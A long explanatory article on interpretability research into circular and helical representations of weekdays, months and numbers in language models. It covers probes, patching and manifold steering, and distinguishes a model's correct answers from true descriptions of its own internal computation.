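# First-Order Readout versus Self-Description of Geometric Representations in Language Models

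## The weekday circle and two questions to ask about it

A language model is a neural network that takes in a text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. As it does this, it produces long lists of numbers, and for some concepts these lists form a shape when plotted as points. The points for the seven days of the week lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks produce their outputs, have asked whether a model uses this circle when it answers a question about days. A separate question is whether the model could report that the circle exists. The two are easy to confuse because a model's answers about days and its statements about its own workings are both in fluent English.

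### From a question to "Thursday"

A model given the question "What day is three days after Monday?" first splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The splits can be odd. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), which describes a tool for inspecting models, reports that one version of Meta's Llama splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each token becomes a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, which the model's layers refine one after another. The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation.

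A layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it. If h is the vector that reaches a layer and F(h) is what the layer computes from it, the next layer receives h + F(h) (*CircuitSteer*, 2026). This running vector is called the residual stream, and every token position has its own. Each layer includes attention, which lets a position read from earlier positions and never from later ones. The model produces its answer at the end of the question, so whatever it computes from "three" and "Monday" has to reach that position. A last step turns the final activation there into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, questions of this form. The model gave most of the probability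 to the right day and most of the rest to that day's neighbours.

Each run of the model produces one token. For a longer reply, the software appends that token to the text and runs the model again, so the same procedure produces both "Thursday" and a sentence in which the model describes itself. An internal state can influence a later sentence about that state, because attention gives later positions access to information computed at earlier ones. Only experiments can show whether the state influenced a given sentence in this way.

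### One direction or a shape

The simplest way for a network to store a concept is as a single direction. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses truthfulness as an example. Subtracting the average activation for several false statements from the average for similar true ones gives a vector that points from false towards true. How far an activation extends along this vector measures how strongly the concept is present. The linear representation hypothesis is the view that models store their concepts this way.

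Weekdays fit badly on a line. Put Monday at 0 and Sunday at 6, and two adjacent days end up farther apart than any other pair. A circle has no such break. Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and place day a at the point

(cos(2πa/7), sin(2πa/7)).

Every day now lies about 51 degrees from the next, including Sunday from Monday, and the days farthest from Monday are Thursday and Friday, at 154 degrees. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found this arrangement in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. It probably comes from the training text. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* explains that "Monday" appears with "Sunday" and "Tuesday" more often than with the other days.

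A concept that takes two numbers to describe may still be two separate one-dimensional concepts. If latitude and longitude vary independently, for example, a model that stores both has one concept for each. Engels and colleagues therefore set a stricter test. They call a feature (their word for a property of the text that the activations encode) irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that never occur together. A circle can't be split in the first way, because fixing one coordinate leaves at most two possible values for the other. Real data meet this definition only to a degree, so Engels and colleagues scored 1,000 candidate groups of features in GPT-2. The circles for weekdays, months and years of the twentieth century all ranked in the top 30. The weekday circle lies in a flat plane inside the much larger space of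 activations, so some researchers would still call it linear, even though the weekday concept can't be reduced to one direction.

"Circle" is also a slight idealisation. Researchers observe seven clusters of activations. Wurgaft and colleagues average each cluster and fit a smooth curve through the seven averages. Such a fitted curve or surface is called a representation manifold. The order of the clusters is a fact about the model, and it is enough to make this a geometric encoding, an arrangement of activations that mirrors relations among the days. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the stretches of curve between the clusters come from the fitting. It takes further evidence to show that these stretches correspond to anything the model represents.

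### Probes, steering and patching

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a property from a language model's activations while the model stays fixed. A common form is ŷ = g(Wh + b), where h is the activation, training sets the numbers in W and b, and g turns the result into a prediction. For weekdays, one can collect activations from many sentences, label each with its day, and adjust W and b until the output is close to that day's point on the circle. Success shows that the information can be extracted from the activations, but not that the model extracts it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, explains that an activation can contain leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer reads. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the method's shortcomings.

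Steering changes an activation in the middle of a run, and the remaining layers continue from the altered value. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same. The usual method adds a vector v, scaled by a chosen strength λ, so that h becomes h + λv. The vector can be the same difference of averages that defines a direction. In *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for such methods, multiplying a vector with an activation gives a score for how strongly a concept is present, and adding the same vector to the activation pushes the output towards that concept. Linear steering moves the activation along a straight line to its target. On the weekday circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes close to the centre, where no day lies. Manifold steering instead follows the fitted curve through Tuesday and Wednesday.

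*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines patching as overwriting some activations during one run with activations stored from a run on a different input, and observing the effect on the output. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". A third run processes the Colosseum sentence, but with the activation at one layer and position copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the output changes to "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference between the two sentences. If the output stays "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else. For weekdays, one would copy the activation at "Tuesday" into the run about Monday and check whether the output changes from "Thursday" to "Friday". One can also copy only part of an activation, such as its two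 coordinates in the plane of the circle, which tests the circle more directly than copying everything. A fully patched activation is one the model produced on some text, whereas steering can create activations that no text would produce, and the model's response to those is harder to interpret.

### Four kinds of output

Suppose someone gives a model the question about Monday and then asks it about itself. The model might output any of the following.

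| Kind of output | Example | True if |
|---|---|---|
| First-order readout | "Thursday" | Thursday is three days after Monday |
| Content report | "I am thinking of Thursday" | the model's activations represent Thursday at that point |
| Format description | "My weekdays lie on a circle" | the activations for the seven days have that arrangement |
| Account of computation | "I moved three steps round the circle" | the layers carried out those steps |

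"Thursday" is a statement about the calendar. The other three are self-descriptions, statements the model makes about its own state, encoding or computation. A different fact makes each of the four true, so a model can get one right and another wrong. There are real cases of several of these combinations.

GPT-2, a model from 2019, has the weekday circle, but Engels and colleagues found that it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly, when random guessing would get about 7. If GPT-2 had said "my weekdays lie on a circle", that would have been true, even though most of its answers were wrong. Llama 3.1 8B also has the circle, and it answers 92% of weekday questions correctly when the step is no longer than a week. But Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that it reaches those answers by adding ordinary numbers. Asked for the month six months after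 August, it computes 6 + 8 = 14, and later layers convert 14 into February. This model could correctly answer "Thursday" and correctly say "my weekdays lie on a circle", but it would be false for it to add "I moved three steps round the circle", even though that sounds like a natural explanation.

A true account can also accompany a wrong answer. Llama 3.1 8B gets some longer month questions wrong, such as "twenty months after October". When Feucht and colleagues patched activations from such failed questions into plain addition problems, the correct sum (30, in this example) came out 63% of the time. So "I added 10 and 20" could be a fair description of the model's computation even though the month it printed was wrong. The difference between a correct answer and a true report is easier to see when the report is about content. A model that answers "Friday" to the question about Monday and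 adds "I am thinking of Friday" may be describing its own state accurately, although its answer is wrong. Another might correctly answer "Thursday" and then deny having any day in mind.

The two questions therefore need different evidence. A calendar is enough to check the answer "Thursday", but showing that the answer came from the circle requires intervening on the circle. To check a content report, researchers need to know independently what the activations represent. They can use a probe to find out, or they can put the content there themselves. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did the latter by adding the vector for a known concept to a model's activations and then asking the model about its thoughts. Even a correct report may not depend on the model's internal state. A model that has already written "Thursday" can report Thursday by rereading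 its own reply. Lindsey's example is a model that correctly describes itself as "a transformer-based language model" because it was trained to, without inspecting its architecture. A self-description must therefore also be grounded, meaning that it would change if the internal state were different.

Checking a format description takes more data. A single run on the question about Monday gives only one point, so researchers have to gather activations for all seven days to see what shape they form. Grounding is also harder to establish here. Descriptions of the weekday circle have been public since 2024, so a model could have learned the sentence "my weekdays lie on a circle" from its training text, just as a person can describe the layout of the visual cortex after reading a textbook. An account of computation has to match the order of steps that interventions reveal, layer by layer. Neither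 the right answer nor the right shape is sufficient evidence for it, and the case of Llama 3.1 8B suggests that the obvious guess from the shape can be wrong.

People can also do things that they cannot accurately describe. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) says that "there are things that we know but cannot tell" and gives the example of a familiar face, which we recognize at a glance although any description we could give would fit millions of other people. Polanyi adds that a cyclist may be entirely wrong about how he keeps his balance and still ride, much as a model can give good answers and a false account of them. The gap in people is only partial, though. In an experiment in *Let's talk about faces*, pairs of participants had to decide by talking whether their two photographs showed the same person, and they were right 72% of the time. The comparison with models is also imperfect, because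 a witness who describes a nose is describing the world. The human counterpart of "my weekdays lie on a circle" would be a statement about how her brain stores faces, which hardly anyone expects from a witness.

Researchers can also ignore the model's words and decide from its activations alone whether a concept is present, which is called white-box concept detection. Wu and colleagues define a detector as a function that takes an activation and returns a yes-or-no label. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how probes have moved from diagnosis to monitoring models for dangerous requests and deceptive intent. For such a detector to work, must the model use the concept to produce its answers, must it be able to describe its representation of the concept, or is neither necessary?

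## How a circular or helical encoding leads to an answer

A model could use the weekday circle in at least two ways to add three days to Monday. It could start at Monday's point on the circle, rotate three steps and read off Thursday, or it could use the circle only to recognise Monday and count some other way. Researchers would find the same circle and the same answer in both cases. To tell the two methods apart, they have to intervene at the layers where the model combines the day and the number. The earliest experiments on the circle intervened before those layers, so they could not show which method the model uses.

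### Finding the circles and changing the day

Engels and colleagues found the circles with an automatic search that had no information about weekdays. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large dictionary. Training penalises each active vector, so the dictionary tends to cover the plane of a circle with many vectors, each close in direction to its neighbours. Two vectors could reach every point in the plane, but both would have to be active for nearly every weekday. Engels and colleagues grouped dictionary vectors that pointed in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and inspected the results. In GPT-2 they found days, months and years each arranged in order round a circle, and in Mistral 7B they found the same for days and months. The circle usually appeared in the second and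 third principal components, the directions of second and third greatest variation. The first component corresponded to intensity, or distance from the centre, so the whole arrangement is closer to a cone.

One experiment gave models prompts such as "Let's do some day of the week math. Two days from Monday is" to test whether they use the circles. Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 weekday and 125 month questions correctly. Both models failed at the same sums written as modular arithmetic (arithmetic in which only the remainder counts), such as "5 + 3 (mod 7)".

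Engels and colleagues intervened at the token that names the day. They reduced the activations there to their five main directions and fitted a probe that maps each activation to its day's point on a circle of radius 1. During a run about Monday, they replaced the two circle coordinates with those of another day, say Friday, and set everything else in the activation to its average over all the prompts. This removes every other trace of Monday, so if the model answers as though the prompt had named Friday, the two coordinates must have encoded the day. In the early layers, this worked almost as well as copying the entire activation from a real run about Friday. The effect fell away around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the end of the prompt and no longer uses the original.

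They also swept the point over a grid, from the centre of the circle out to twice its radius. In Mistral 7B the answer depended on the angle of the point, as expected if the angle encodes the day. The circle was not just a product of the probe. With the plane from the dictionary search, the intervention at layer 8 shifted the scores by 2.01, compared with 2.58 for the probe. The same plane still shifted them by 2.32 at layer 6, where the probe fitted at layer 8 had almost no effect. A phrase like "very late on Monday" also moved the point towards Tuesday, though Gupta and colleagues have since re-examined what the stretches between days mean.

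Engels and colleagues concluded that the circles are "the fundamental unit of computation" in these tasks, but their interventions show only that the model reads the day from the circle. Each intervention changes the day at its own token, before the model has combined it with a number, so the results would be the same whether the model then rotates around the circle or counts.

### Adding by turning

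The idea that a model might rotate comes from work on plain numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add two numbers below 100, which the three models do correctly 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% of the time. They propose that the activation for a number a has the form

helix(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/T₁), sin(2πa/T₁), …, cos(2πa/T₄), sin(2πa/T₄)]

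with periods T of 2, 5, 10 and 100. C is a matrix that they fit by regression, and it places these nine quantities in the model's activation space. Each pair of cosine and sine is a circle on which the number returns to its starting point after T steps. The linear term a keeps growing, so it pulls each circle out into a helix, like a spiral staircase. With four periods there are four circles that share one upward direction. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* gives the example of 17, which sits at position 1 on the circle of period 2, at 2 on the circle of period 5, at 7 on the circle of period 10, and at 17 on the circle of period 100.

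Kantamneni and Tegmark broke GPT-J's number activations down into frequencies and found that the periods 2, 5 and 10 stood out. They also chose 100, partly because it was strong too and partly because people write numbers in base 10. To test the fit, they inserted the helix's version of a number in place of the real activation and measured how much the score of the matching answer rose. At the best layer for addition, the helix raised the score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real activation, 6.13 for the same number of principal components and 3.09 for a polynomial with as many terms. The helix did worse than the principal components on integer division, on multiplication by 1.5 and on solving x − a = 0, so it probably doesn't fully describe how these models store numbers.

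On a helix, addition can be a rotation. On the circle of period T, the number a lies at the angle 2πa/T. Turn from there by 2πb/T and the point arrives at 2π(a + b)/T, which is where a + b belongs. A network has no dial to turn, but it can get the same result by multiplying and subtracting, because

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and a similar rule gives the sine. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks trained only on modular addition. In GPT-J they traced it through four stages:

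1. The model represents a and b as helices at their own tokens.
2. A few attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy both helices to the last token.
3. The MLPs of layers 14 to 18 produce the helix for a + b. (An MLP is the block of artificial neurons that follows attention in each layer.)
4. The MLPs of layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the possible answers.

The third stage matters most here and is the least certain. Kantamneni and Tegmark show that the model takes in two helices and produces something close to the helix for the sum. They suspect that it uses the trigonometric rule above but could not isolate that step. Researchers have found that even tiny networks can use a different method, which they call the Pizza algorithm. The helix for a + b had less influence on the answer in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models.

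Applying all this to the calendar assumes that the model's seven-point circle for the days of the week is there because the model computes with it. If it does, then with a period of 7, "three days after" would be a turn of about 154 degrees.

### Why text produces circles

A circle can appear in a model that does no arithmetic at all. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, looked at word embeddings, an older and much simpler kind of language model that learns one vector per word from how often words appear near each other. They found that how often two months appear together depends almost entirely on how far apart they are in the year. Number the months from 0 to 11, and let K(d) measure how much more often than chance two months d apart occur together. Word embeddings learn the strongest patterns in the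 table of all these values, meaning patterns that the table only rescales when it multiplies them. A cosine wave over the year is one:

Σⱼ K(i − j) cos(2πj/12) = λ cos(2πi/12), where λ = Σ_d K(d) cos(2πd/12).

This holds because K is the same forwards and backwards, which makes the leftover sine terms cancel. A sine wave is rescaled by the same λ, so the two patterns are equally strong. Plotting each month's value on one pattern against its value on the other gives a circle.

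Real text comes close to this. Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, checked it on 17 million tokens of Wikipedia. The average for each distance accounted for 87% of the variation between individual pairs of months, and neighbouring months were about 31 degrees apart, compared with 30 on a perfect circle. Even when Karkada and colleagues deleted every count of two months occurring together, the months still formed a ring in the right order, because other words also vary with the season. For example, "ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite.

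Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, got the same circle from an autoencoder that compresses lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. They contrast it with a network trained on modular addition, whose training data contain no such correlations between numbers. That network also forms circles, because it needs cosines and sines to do its task. It answered 94% of problems correctly when Prieto and colleagues kept only those coordinates, and 3% when they removed them. They suggest checking whether a circle's layout matches how often its items occur together. The month circle passes that test, so we needn't invoke computation to explain why it exists. A model might still have learned to compute with a circle it inherited from the text, and only interventions can settle whether it did.

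### Six months after August

Feucht and colleagues ran those interventions on Llama 3.1 8B, using questions about months, weekdays and hours, and plain sums such as "6 + 8 =". Even without intervention, the model's mistakes fit badly with rotation around a circle, where going from November to March is no harder than going from January to May. The model answered every month question correctly when the starting month's number (January is 1) plus the number of months added was at most 12, but only 55% when the sum passed 12 and the answer fell in the next year. It seems to treat the year as having a beginning and an end. Questions about hours showed a similar gap, with 100% correct when the answer didn't wrap around and 61% when it did.

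#### Where the month and the number meet

To find where the model combines its two inputs, Feucht and colleagues searched for small parts of an activation that carry one piece of information each. Take two prompts, an original o and a second prompt c, with activations h_o and h_c at the same layer and position. Replace the original activation with

h = h_o + R(Rᵀh_c − Rᵀh_o)

where the columns of R are perpendicular directions of length 1. This copies the part of h_c that lies along those directions and leaves the rest of h_o alone. Suppose the original prompt asks for two months after April and the second for six months after October. If R picks out the starting month and nothing else, the patched model should answer December, two months after October. Training adjusts R, with the model itself frozen, until such patches have the predicted effect as often as possible. Feucht and colleagues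 then tested each R on 512 pairs of prompts that they had set aside. For months and weekdays, eight directions out of 4,096 were enough.

At the last token of the prompt, the decisive change happens in the layer 18 MLP. Patching can change the starting point and the step separately just before this MLP, and can change the answer as a unit just after it. For months, the accuracy of patching the starting point drops by about 80 points across this MLP. The table gives the share of test patches that had the predicted effect.

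| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Step, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain addition | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Feucht and colleagues searched for a layer separately in each task and found the same one each time, including for plain addition, which has no cycle. This suggested a shared mechanism.

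They also looked for the circle at that position, using the kind of probe Engels and colleagues had introduced. The circle was present across the layers at the token that names the month or day. At the last token, no probe reliably found a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25. So for several layers the model holds information that determines the answer, but not as the calendar circle. These probes search just the five main directions of variation and could miss a fainter circle, so this result is only suggestive. The patching experiments that followed are stronger evidence.

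#### Moving sums between tasks

If the model answers the August question by adding 6 and 8, its state after layer 18 should be interchangeable with its state after "6 + 8 =". Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant part of the activation from that sum into month questions, and the model tended to answer February. Across months, weekdays and hours, such patches produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time. For months, they did so about as often as the model answers comparable questions correctly without patching.

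In the reverse patch, copying the activation from "six months after August" into an unrelated addition problem made the model print 14. It never made the model more likely to print a month. Patches for totals of 3 and 15 produced 3 and 15 respectively, even though both totals mean March and would be the same point on a circle with twelve positions. If the model had rotated around the month circle, it could not have told the two totals apart, so the sum must exist in some other form before the model reduces it to a month.

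The patches recovered the right sum in only a little over 60% of cases, even counting those in which the model printed 114 instead of 14. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model leaves the hundreds digit unspecified because calendar questions never require it.

The same patch also recovered the right total in 63% of interventions on failed month questions, such as the one about twenty months after October. In those cases the model had added correctly but failed to convert the total into a month. Its accuracy on month questions fits this pattern, falling from 100% for totals up to 12 to 68% for totals from 13 to 24 and 31% for larger totals. Something in the conversion goes wrong more often when the model has to subtract more twelves. When the model errs, the probability lands at a consistent distance from the right month.

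#### How the model gets 14

Feucht and colleagues next asked what form the sum takes. They trained probes only on plain addition to read the cosine and sine of the sum for every period from 1 to 150. The probes worked best at periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The same circles appeared when they applied these probes to month and weekday questions, even though neither 12 nor 7 is among those six periods. On these questions, the probes for periods 2, 5 and 10 overlapped most with the directions that carry the answer.

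Llama 3.1 8B does perform a kind of rotation, but on circles that represent numbers. Goodfire works through 6 + 8 using remainders on the circles of period 2, 5 and 10. The table extends this example with the angles and the circle of period 20.

| Period of the circle | Position of 6 | Position of 8 | Position of the sum | Totals from 2 to 24 at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (0°) | 0 (0°) | 0 (0°) | all even totals |
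| 5 | 1 (72°) | 3 (216°) | 4 (288°) | 4, 9, 14, 19, 24 |
| 10 | 6 (216°) | 8 (288°) | 4 (144°) | 4, 14, 24 |
| 20 | 6 (108°) | 8 (144°) | 14 (252°) | 14 |

On the circle of period 10, for example, 216° and 288° add up to 504°, which is one full turn plus 144°. That is the position of 4, the last digit of 14. The first three circles fix only the last digit, so they can't distinguish 14, which means February, from 4, which means April. The model also needs information about the tens, which a circle of period 20 would provide. Conversely, short periods help where long ones are imprecise. On a circle of period 100, 14 is less than 4° from 13 and from 15, but on the circle of period 2 it lies directly opposite both.

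A small group of neurons carries this out. Feucht and colleagues scored each neuron in the MLP of layer 18, from 0 to 1, by how much its output overlaps with the directions that carry the sum. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total, scored above 0.4, a threshold the researchers chose by eye. Each of the 28 responds at regular intervals as the sum rises, with a period from the same list, and adds to the circle of that period. When the researchers set all 28 to zero, accuracy fell from 95% to 24% on plain addition, from 81% to 37% on months and from 92% to 41% on weekdays. When they silenced the remaining neurons in that MLP instead, accuracy fell only to 86%, 78% and 90%. Two of the 28 track whether the sum is odd or even, and removing just those two shifted probability from the right answer to its neighbours.

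The neurons also suggest how the model combines its inputs. In Llama 3.1 8B, each neuron takes two readings of the activation and multiplies them. In about 17 of the 28 neurons, one reading depends mainly on the starting month, day or hour and the other on the step. In one neuron of period 5, for instance, the first reading is strong when the starting value is a multiple of five, and the second is strong when the step is 1, 6, 11 and so on. The trigonometric rule for adding angles requires multiplication, so these neurons can at least perform the right kind of operation. No single neuron holds the sum, but the outputs of the neurons of each period, which have different directions, combine to point to the right position on the circle.

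#### How complete the account is

The hardest test of these circles was to set them by hand. In "What month is four months after March?" the total is 7. Feucht and colleagues moved the activation to the position for 6 on each circle and expected the model to answer June instead of July. Averaged over all prompts, this worked, but only when they made the circles ten times their natural size. Results also varied between prompts. Steering "Seven months after January" succeeded for most targets, while steering "Three months after January" largely failed. If later layers used only the circles, points at their normal distance from the centre should have been enough. Goodfire calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason. The patching is stronger evidence that the model adds in base 10, because it moved activations that the model had produced, at their natural strength.

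The results for weekdays are messier than those for months. When Feucht and colleagues patched weekday questions into addition, the answers were four higher than expected, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. "Three days after Monday" would then be 5 + 3 = 8. They got the most consistent results in the steering experiment by counting Saturday as 0. The two numberings are closer than they look, since Saturday is 10 under the first, and circles of period 2, 5 and 10 put 10 and 0 at the same point. Feucht and colleagues do not claim to understand how the model numbers the days, but they are confident that it uses the addition neurons for them, and the effect of removing those neurons supports this.

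The conversion from 14 to February, where the number 12 has to come in, is still unexplained. Feucht and colleagues did not analyse it. They also did not test questions that count backwards or ask how far apart two months are, which the model may handle differently.

### A true shape and a false method

Llama 3.1 8B starts with a circular encoding of the month in the question, converts the month to a number, adds without using the circle, and produces a circular encoding of the answer a few layers before the end. A circular encoding therefore does not imply a circular computation, and a description of the model can be correct about the encoding's format but wrong about how the model computes the answer.

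Much of what Engels and colleagues found still holds. The circles exist, the automatic search found them, and moving the day to another point on the circle changes a model's answer. Feucht and colleagues also recovered the input circle at the token that names the day. But the stronger interpretation, that the model does the arithmetic on the circle, does not hold for Llama 3.1 8B. The experiments by Engels and colleagues could not have distinguished rotation from addition, because changing the input day changes the answer in either case.

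Other evidence that models use such shapes has the same limit. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, gave models short passages about three people and asked, for example, which of them took a bus first. They fitted circles, lines and clusters to the activations for dates, times and durations, and kept whichever shape best matched the distances between points. Random noise along the directions of the fitted shape made the models' answers worse, while equal noise in random directions had little effect. The answers therefore depend on information along those directions. But the noise destroys that information for every later step, so the experiment can't show whether any of those steps follows the shape. Steering along a fitted curve comes closer to testing this, because it changes the activation's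 position while keeping it on the shape.

It is also possible that another model does rotate. Engels and colleagues studied Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and Feucht and colleagues warn that their mechanism may not extend beyond Llama 3.1 8B. *Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take that warning seriously. It reports that language models arrive at similar periodic representations of numbers but can differ fundamentally in the functional structure they learn. Two models could therefore both represent weekdays on a circle, yet the sentence "I moved three steps round it" could be true of only one of them.

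## What steering along the weekday circle shows

Wurgaft and colleagues moved activations around the weekday circle in small steps and recorded the model's answer at each step, because replacing Monday with Friday in one jump reveals nothing about the path between them. They wanted to know whether the circular shape affects the answers or whether a straight line from one day to another would work just as well. They used Llama 3.1 8B and intervened at layer 28 of 32. By then the model has finished its base-10 addition, so the circle represents answers. The experiment can therefore show how the model turns a finished answer into a word, but not how it computed the answer.

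### One curve for activations, another for answers

The 49 prompts combined every starting day with every step from one to seven. Wurgaft and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. They reduced its 4,096 numbers to 64, keeping the directions in which the activations vary most, and averaged the results across prompts with the same correct answer. For example, "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday" both count towards the average for Wednesday. They then joined the seven averages with a closed cubic spline, a smooth loop made of cubic pieces. They placed each average on the loop by its angle in the plane of the two main directions, so the order of the days came from the activations themselves.

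They did the same for the model's answers. An answer here is a probability distribution, a list of eight numbers that add up to 1. Seven are the probabilities of the days, with spellings such as "Monday" and "monday" added together, and the eighth covers every other token. To fit a curve through such lists, one needs a measure of how far apart two of them are. Wurgaft and colleagues used the Hellinger distance, which for two distributions p and q is

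d(p, q) = (1/√2) · √( Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² ).

The Hellinger distance between two probability distributions is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no possible outcome in common. Apart from a constant factor, it is the straight-line distance between the distributions after each probability is replaced by its square root. Taking square roots gives small probabilities more weight. For example, 0.04 becomes 0.2, while 0.90 becomes only about 0.95.

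The answers form a circle because of the small probabilities the model gives to the wrong days. Suppose, for illustration, that it gives 90% to the right day, 4% to each neighbouring day and 0.5% to each of the other four. The distribution for Thursday is then 0.76 from Friday's, 0.89 from Saturday's and 0.90 from Sunday's. If the model instead spread the leftover 10% evenly over the six wrong days, all seven distributions would be equally far apart, with no order. Because Llama 3.1 8B favours the neighbours, its seven average distributions lie roughly on a loop in calendar order, which nobody had reported before. The spline through them is the behaviour manifold, the counterpart of the representation manifold.

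If the two loops match, days that are far apart along one should be far apart along the other. The correlation between the two sets of distances was 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months. When Wurgaft and colleagues measured distances in activation space in a straight line instead of along the curve, the correlation with distances on the behaviour manifold fell to 0.89 for weekdays and 0.53 for months.

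These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Seven averages give only 21 distances, so the researchers added four points between every pair of days on each curve, and most of the points they compared come from the fitting, not from prompts. Some agreement is also guaranteed, because when two curves pass through the same items in the same order, distance along either one grows with the number of items in between. The correlations do show that the gaps between neighbours have similar proportions on both curves. The researchers had to intervene to show that the activations' position on the curve affects the answers.

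### From Monday to Thursday in 50 steps

Let h₀ be the average activation for Monday, h₁ the average for Thursday, and t a number that runs from 0 to 1. Linear steering replaces the model's activation with

(1 − t)h₀ + t h₁,

and manifold steering replaces it with

s((1 − t)u₀ + t u₁).

Here u₀ and u₁ are the positions of Monday and Thursday on the fitted curve, and s turns a position into the activation at that point. If we measure positions in days, Monday is at 0 and Thursday is at 3. Halfway through, manifold steering has reached position 1.5, on the curve between Tuesday and Wednesday. Linear steering has reached the average of the Monday and Thursday activations, which on a perfect circle would lie more than three quarters of the way from the circle to its centre.

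Wurgaft and colleagues took 50 values of t for each pair of days. They inserted each resulting activation at the last token of 16 randomly chosen prompts, let the remaining layers run, and averaged the output distributions. Along the curve, the probability moved from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday. Along the straight line, it jumped between days that are not neighbours, which the researchers call "teleportation". Near the middle of some straight paths, tokens outside the set of possible answers together had more probability than any single answer.

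To compare the two methods, they measured how far each of the 50 distributions lay from the nearest point on the behaviour manifold and summed the results. The measure, −log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ), is closely related to the Hellinger distance and is 0 for a distribution on the manifold. For weekdays, the total was 0.34 with manifold steering and 0.93 with linear steering. Across all four of their tasks, linear steering deviated 2.8 times as much on average. The weekday deviations are small, averaging less than 0.02 per point even with linear steering, but a few bad points in the middle of a path can matter to someone who wants to control a model.

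Some of the gap between 0.34 and 0.93 may come from how much of the activation each method changed, rather than from the shape of the path. Manifold steering changed 64 components of the activation and left the rest as the prompt had produced it. Linear steering replaced the whole activation with a mixture of two averages, which also erased any other information the activation contained.

In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) limited both methods to 64 components, using the instruction-tuned version of the same model, and the advantage of the curve disappeared. On their scale, the deviation for weekdays was 0.1014 for the straight line and 0.1011 for the spline. But neither method steered well. At the end of the path, the target day was the most likely next token for only 29% of weekday pairs. For months, both methods always ended with the target month as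 the most likely token, and the straight line did slightly better (0.1116 against 0.1152). However, some month was the most likely token at fewer than one in five points along the way. These results cast doubt on the size of the original advantage but don't explain it. A straight line limited to the same 64 components still needs to be tested in the original set-up.

### From answers back to activations

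Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in the opposite direction. They chose a path along the behaviour manifold, for instance from Thursday to Sunday, and marked 20 distributions on it. An optimiser then searched for a path of activations that would make the model produce those distributions. It started from the straight line between the two days and could adjust 32 of the 64 components. The optimiser had no information about the fitted activation curve, but the path it found bent towards that curve. They scored the match with R², which would be 1 if a path lay exactly on the curve. For weekdays, the optimised path scored 0.77 and the straight line scored 0.42.

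This is better evidence for the link than the smooth transitions are, because the optimiser started from the straight line, which lay in the same 64-component space. The recovery is still only partial, which is to be expected because many different activations would have given the same answers. The eight probabilities add up to 1, so the optimiser had only seven independent numbers to match at each point, and 32 components to match them with.

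The same three tests gave similar results on other tasks. In the letters task the model moves one or two places forward in the alphabet, and in the ages task it adds as many as ten years to someone's age. Neither sequence returns to its start, so the fitted curves are open. In the table, a high correlation, a low deviation and a high R² are evidence for the curve.

| Task | Correlation with distances between answers: along the curve / straight | Deviation from natural answers: manifold / linear steering | R² with the activation curve: optimised path / straight line |
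|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 / 0.89 | 0.34 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.42 |
| Months | 0.89 / 0.53 | 0.36 / 1.09 | 0.75 / 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.999 / 0.71 | 2.42 / 6.95 | 0.78 / 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.999 / 0.36 | 5.21 / 13.49 | 0.47 / 0.24 |

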